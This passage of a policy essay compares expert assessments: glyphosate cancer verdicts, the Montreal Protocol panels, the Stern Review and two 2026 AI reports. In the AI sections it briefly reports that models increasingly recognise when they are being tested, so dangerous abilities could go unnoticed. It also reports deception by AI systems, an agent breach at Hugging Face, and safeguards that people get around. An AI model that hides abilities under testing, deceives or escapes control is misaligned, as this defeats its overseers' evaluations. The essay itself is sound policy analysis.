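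For the UN Panel, this would mean publishing a procedure for thematic briefs. The procedure could set out which incidents qualify, which sources members must consult, and how they will treat information from the company involved. The Panel could also keep a list of outside specialists who have agreed to read a draft within a few days. The mistaken laptop reference and WHO's wrong risk level suggest that even a short check of each claim against its source would be worth the time.

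Scheduled revision also helps keep fast assessments reliable. ECDC corrected its rating in little more than two weeks because it was already publishing regular updates, and the Safety Report could revisit its Key Updates in the next full edition. A promise to revise "as needed" is weaker, because busy experts can always decide that no revision is needed yet. Aviation's anniversary statement is a useful model because it obliges investigators to report even when they have nothing final to announce. Morse and colleagues proposed something close to this for the UN, with preliminary drafts followed by final versions. The Panel could set a revision date for each brief and state in the new version which findings had changed and why.

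Labels have the weakest record of the three. ECDC's "low" still sounded reassuring when qualified by "currently", and newspapers assigned blame for the Air India crash even though the report was labelled "preliminary". A general label applies to the whole document, so readers can't use it to distinguish the solid parts from the speculative ones. "Advance unedited version" is even less informative because it describes only the state of the prose.

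Labelling each finding would be more useful. In the brief on the OpenAI incident, the Panel could have marked the sequence of events as established by both companies, the explanation of the agents' behaviour as disputed, and the implications for future systems as judgement. It could also have followed the investigators' timetable by publishing the facts within 30 days of OpenAI's official report and its own interpretation some months later, after outside review. The facts would then have appeared by 25 September, only four days later than the brief did.

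## Do parallel assessments support or contradict each other?

There are now several scientific assessments of AI, so a government that distrusts one can turn to another. Parallel reports help most when each answers its own question and readers can see how the answers fit together. If reports seem to answer the same question differently and nobody explains why, they do the most harm. The two main AI reports of 2026 agree on most of what they both cover, but they share people and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

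### Three verdicts on one weedkiller

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) disagreed. In May 2016, a meeting on pesticide residues run jointly by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also found a cancer risk unlikely. To the public, the WHO appeared to have contradicted itself in little more than a year.

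| Body | What it asked | Studies it used | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Published or publicly available studies | Probably |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Is the active ingredient a cancer hazard, and can the EU safely approve it? | Published studies and manufacturers' unpublished ones | Unlikely to be a hazard |
| FAO/WHO meeting, May 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | Published studies and manufacturers' unpublished ones | Unlikely |

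Officials usually explain the split by the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is how likely that harm is at people's actual exposure. IARC judges only hazard, and puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate. The category reflects how strong the evidence is, so it doesn't measure how dangerous it is to eat red meat.

This explains the gap between IARC and the FAO/WHO meeting well. IARC's human evidence came mainly from people who handled weedkillers at work, while the meeting considered only exposure through food. But the explanation does not account for EFSA's conclusion, because EFSA was also judging hazard. The European Chemicals Agency, whose classifications concern hazard alone, also declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017.

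Much of the remaining gap came from the choice of studies. IARC uses only research that outsiders can read, whereas EFSA also had the full reports of unpublished animal studies paid for by manufacturers. Benbrook (2019) found a similar pattern when he compared IARC with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on whether glyphosate damages genes. The EPA relied mostly on manufacturers' studies, 99 per cent of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70 per cent of which found damage. Many of the published studies tested the finished weedkiller, which contains other chemicals, whereas the manufacturers mostly tested pure glyphosate. Benbrook had worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but readers can check his count.

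IARC's rule could also exclude evidence in glyphosate's favour. Reuters reported in 2017 that when Aaron Blair chaired IARC's expert group, he knew of unpublished results from a large study of American pesticide users that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. The study, published in 2018, covered about 54,000 people and found no overall association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer IARC had been most concerned about.

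The experts also read the same data differently. In one study of male mice, with about 50 in each group, pathologists initially counted no kidney tumours in the undosed animals, none at the low dose, one at the middle dose and three at the high dose. A test for a trend across all four groups is statistically significant, but a test comparing only the high-dose and undosed groups is not, because three tumours against none would occur by chance about one time in eight. IARC gave weight to such trends, while EFSA relied more on comparisons between groups and on how often these tumours appear in untreated mice generally.

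Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but mandate seems to explain most of the difference between the two WHO-linked bodies, while evidence and method seem to explain most of the difference between IARC and EFSA. A minister who had heard only the explanation about hazard and risk would therefore have misunderstood why IARC and EFSA disagreed.

### What the dispute did to trust and regulation

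Critics on each side found reasons to doubt the other side's experts. Alan Boobis, who chaired the FAO/WHO meeting, held an unpaid post at an institute whose parent group had received money from Monsanto. Christopher Portier, who had advised the IARC meeting, later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto. Newspapers reported that long passages of the German draft behind EFSA's conclusion matched the manufacturers' application. The German agency replied that it was normal to reproduce an applicant's text before commenting on it.

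More than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate. The European Commission had first proposed renewing its EU licence for 15 years, but in 2017 governments voted 18 to nine, with one abstention, to renew it for only five. In 2023 they could not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the licence for ten years on its own authority. California, whose law refers directly to IARC's classifications, listed glyphosate as a known carcinogen in 2017. The following year a California jury awarded a groundskeeper $289 million, which the courts later cut to about $20 million.

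The dispute also did some good, because two separate assessments exposed a reliance on unpublished studies that a single assessment might have left hidden. In 2019 a European court ordered EFSA to release those studies, and since 2021 the EU has published most of the studies that companies submit about food safety.

The WHO also seems to have learned from it. When IARC and a joint FAO/WHO committee both reviewed the sweetener aspartame in 2023, they announced their results together. IARC called it "possibly carcinogenic", and the committee saw no reason to change the safe daily limit. The announcement explained how both could be true. Some headlines were still alarming, partly because IARC's conclusion had leaked two weeks earlier, but there was no comparable fight between the agencies.

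### Three panels for one treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has had parallel assessments almost from the start. One panel studies the atmosphere, another examines what ozone loss does to health, crops and ecosystems, and a third, on technology, works out which substitutes exist and what they cost. All three produce a full report about every four years, and their co-chairs then write a joint synthesis. The technology panel also reports every year, because industrial processes change faster than the stratosphere does.

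Governments set the panels' terms of reference and nominate many of the experts, but they do not approve the text. Industry takes part more than it does in most assessments, because the people who know whether a refrigerator will work with a different coolant tend to be employed by companies that make refrigerators or coolants. Parson (2003) argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* that these experts' practical knowledge was one of the main reasons governments could tighten the treaty so quickly.

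| Panel reports | Treaty change that followed |
|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990: rich countries to end use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2000 instead of halving it |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992: the deadline moves to 1996, and the treaty covers more chemicals |
| 2006 | Montreal, 2007: an earlier end to HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs |
| 2014 | Kigali, 2016: cuts to HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

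The panels were one cause among several. The largest CFC producer, DuPont, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and the ozone hole had already frightened the public. Governments can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without every country ratifying the change, so a new finding could lead to a new limit within a couple of years.

An episode in 2018 shows how the panels complement each other. Atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Governments asked the scientific panel how large the emissions were and the technology panel where they might come from, and neither panel could have answered the other's question. The technology panel judged that someone was probably making CFC-11 for insulating foam. Other researchers traced much of the increase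 to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

AI is harder to divide among separate assessments than ozone depletion. A chemist can measure CFC-11 without knowing what a refrigerator costs, but an assessor judging how dangerous an AI agent is must also know what safeguards its developer has installed and how people use it.

### Joining the work later

Bodies with separate mandates can also hold joint meetings on subjects that overlap. The IPCC and IPBES held their first in December 2020, bringing together 50 experts online for four days. Their report, published in June 2021, concluded that governments would fail to solve either climate change or biodiversity loss unless they tackled both together. It also identified measures that help one and harm the other, such as planting bioenergy crops over very large areas. Separate assessments might contradict each other on those crops,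 because they can help limit climate change but harm biodiversity.

Governments did not approve the workshop report, and neither body formally endorsed it. This made it much quicker to produce than a joint assessment, which would have needed two plenaries to agree, but it also left governments free to ignore it. Workshops like this suit questions that fall between two mandates. However, this one came more than eight years after IPBES was founded, which is a long time to leave such a large conflict unexamined.

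The 2006 Stern Review had no formal tie to the UN. Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked the economist Nicholas Stern to write it. Stern estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5 per cent of world output every year, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent. He presented the work at UN climate talks in Nairobi within weeks of its publication, and the IPCC discussed it in its next assessment.

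Many economists disagreed with Stern, most of all about how much weight to give to future damage. If D is the damage, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until it happens, then its value today is

value today = D / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, close to Stern's, damage of $1 million a century from now is valued at about $249,000 today. At 5 per cent, nearer to the rates his critic William Nordhaus used, it is valued at about $7,600. Two careful economists could therefore accept the same climate science and still reach values that differ by a factor of 33. But anyone could see that the discount rate caused the difference, and could redo the calculation with another rate. In the glyphosate dispute, readers had to compare long technical documents, some of them secret, to find the cause of the disagreement.

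### The two AI reports side by side

The Safety Report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* by BISI, a British security think tank. The UN Panel's preliminary report is about a quarter as long and has 386 references.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, mostly general-purpose |
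| AI built for a single task | Mostly left out | Covered, especially in health, science, education and farming |
| Human rights and the environment | Left mainly to other assessments | Covered |
| Newest evidence | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Company sources | Marked in the reference list | Not marked |
| People using AI each week | At least 700 million | More than a billion |

The difference in the last row is the easiest to explain, since AI gained users between the two reports. The reports also seem to differ on how long a task AI agents can complete. Bengio and colleagues write that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI prints a chart of METR's measurements with a scale that runs to four hours. AI had improved in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arises because Bengio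 and colleagues describe tasks that agents complete reliably, whereas METR's headline measure requires success only half the time.

The reports agree closely on testing. The experts in both warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The Panel goes a little further and describes deception by AI systems as "increasingly observed in practice".

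The two also agree on the facts about jobs. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among exposed American workers aged 22 to 25, and near-zero effects in Denmark. It takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Institutions are only one possible explanation, however, because the American and Danish studies also used different data and methods.

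Assessments of loss of control can appear to contradict each other. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control even today. The breach at Hugging Face happened in between, so some of the change reflects new evidence.

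The rest of the difference comes from how the two documents define loss of control. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The Panel's brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The breach does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped the agents, but it comes much closer to meeting the Panel's. Neither document explains the difference, and a minister who asks whether AI has already escaped human control could get different answers from the two groups, although the same scientist leads both.

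The reports also differ slightly on the evidence dilemma, although the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report for it. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues warn against acting too early as well as too late. The Panel acknowledges that early decisions rest on thin evidence but stresses the harm of acting too late. Someone who read only the UN version would see a stronger case for acting quickly than the Safety Report supports.

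### What counts as AI

Assessors can also misunderstand each other if they define their subject differently. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four official definitions and finds that people gradually disappear from them.

| Definition | Where people appear |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define the system's objectives, and someone designs it |
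| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit"; no mention of humans or design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | As in 2023, but the system is again "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act"; no mention of objectives or designers |

Salvaggio argues that the UN wording makes AI look like an independent force, which hides the companies that decide what it does. In his view, Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways their designers did not expect also directs attention to the machine instead of its makers, as does the industry's own publicity.

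The comparison is useful and the trend in the wording is real, but the conclusion is less secure. The OECD removed the reference to humans from its definition in 2023, before the Panel existed. The UN passage is a loose introduction, qualified by "broadly speaking", whereas the EU's is a legal definition that determines which products a law covers. Salvaggio also acknowledges that, elsewhere in the same report, the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

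The Safety Report gives another reason to doubt that Bengio's views explain the Panel's wording. He has the final say over the report, so one would expect the same wording there. Instead, it defines general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from data, and goes straight on to describe how developers build them.

A less political difference, over what counts as general-purpose AI, may matter more to readers who want to compare findings. The Safety Report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, because scientists can adapt such models to many other tasks. The Panel credits task-specific AI with most of the measured benefits in science and medicine. It gives an earlier version of AlphaFold as an example of what AI has done for science, but doesn't say whether AlphaFold is task-specific or general-purpose. Under the Safety Report's definition,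 some of the benefits the Panel credits to task-specific AI could count as benefits of general-purpose AI.

### A research agenda

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), also published in July 2026, could add to the confusion because of its name. It sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries think researchers should work on next, and came out of a two-day meeting that Singapore organised in May. Unlike an assessment, this agenda starts from the gaps in existing research. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a complement to the Safety Report.

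The agenda covers ways to assess risk, build trustworthy systems, control them once they are in use, and make society more resilient. Resilience became a separate heading this year because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

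Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. Their involvement would be a serious problem in a report on how dangerous these companies' products are. It is easier to defend in a list of research questions, because the companies will have to do some of the research. They could still steer the agenda towards problems that suit them, such as technical fixes rather than limits on what they release.

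The agenda's claims about present risks need careful reading alongside the two assessments. Casper and Mindermann write that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. The Panel says the actual extent of the danger is poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much practical barriers, such as difficulty obtaining materials, still hold people back.

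These statements are compatible in the same way as the WHO's two verdicts on glyphosate. A test score measures what a model can do, which is closer to a hazard than to a risk. The risk also depends on who tries to use the model, what else they need and whether anyone stops them. Nobody has yet published a joint explanation like the one the WHO gave for aspartame.

### One scientist at the head of both

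Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He also belongs to the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the UK government. These groups have other links besides him.

| Person | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | Steering committee |
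| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser | Member | – |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser | Member | – |
| Leslie Teo | – | Member | Contributor |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | – | Steering committee |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer | – | Contributor |
| Stephen Casper | Writer | – | Lead writer |
| Sören Mindermann | Adviser to the chair | – | Lead writer |

Mila, Bengio's institute, helps run the Safety Report's secretariat. It says several members of its community also contributed to the UN's preliminary report.

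The Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, before the Panel had met. Most of the adjustment so far has come from the Safety Report. The Panel calls other groups' assessments valuable but limited by geography, subject or a lack of continuity.

The Panel's report draws on the 2026 Safety Report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. The Panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times, under two different numbers in its reference list. For some claims, including the warning that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, the Safety Report is the only source cited. A diplomat who reads the same point in both reports may think that two groups of experts reached it separately, when one has repeated the other.

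A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each report has a chance p of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, and let c measure how closely their errors go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The chance that both are wrong is then

p<sup>2</sup> + c × p × (1 − p)

If each report has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is one half, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent. If they always err together, it is 10 per cent, and the second report adds no protection. Nobody knows the real values, but shared leaders, sources and citations all increase the correlation.

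Bengio also has more influence over the Safety Report, whose final wording he decides, than over the Panel, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Maria Ressa. The Panel's chapters on culture, children and farming have little to do with his usual subjects. But people hear the co-chairs more than they read the chapters. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said at the July launch that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Both reports contain similar warnings, so an outsider can't easily tell whether he was speaking for the Panel, the Safety Report or himself.

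One person holds both posts for good reasons. Few AI scientists have comparable standing with governments, and the Panel's members elected him knowing about his other role. But if he misjudges something important, neither group is well placed to correct the other in public.

### Whether the Safety Report will continue

The Safety Report's future is not guaranteed. Britain commissioned and hosted the second edition, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A third edition appears to have no public date, and the countries involved have not announced a permanent host. The team was still active in mid-2026, when Clare, one of the two lead writers, listed the report as his affiliation in the Singapore Consensus. Every edition so far has appeared in time for an AI summit, so the 2027 summit would be the obvious occasion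 for the next.

Its only visible formal link to the UN is the seat that the UK government gave the UN on the advisory panel, which carries no vote on the text. Pouget and colleagues suggested stronger arrangements, such as a memorandum of understanding, but none seems to exist. If Britain stopped paying for the secretariat, the UN would have no obligation to take it over.

The Panel could cover most of the same subjects, but not yet in the same depth. Its chapter on security, cyberattacks and the environment is three pages long, while the Safety Report has seven pages on cyberattacks alone. The Panel would also have to find and judge the evidence itself where it now relies on the Safety Report. That would make its findings more independent, but it would mean much more work for 40 people who already have other jobs.
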